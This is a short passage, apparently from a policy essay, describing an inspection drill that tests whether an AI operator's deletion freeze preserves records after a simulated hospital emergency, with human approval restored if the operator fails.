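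The second half of the drill tests paragraph 6. The inspector asks the operator, the developer and the cloud provider each to create a dummy record that their software will delete automatically that night. At two in the morning, someone calls the operator's emergency number and reports a fictitious lockout at a small hospital. If all three records still exist later that morning, the freeze on deletion worked. An operator that fails either half of the drill would have to put a person back in charge of approvals until it passes.

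If an inspector had asked the deployer in the hospital case on day −50 for a single transcript from two months earlier, the deployer could not have produced one, but would have had fifty days to fix the problem.
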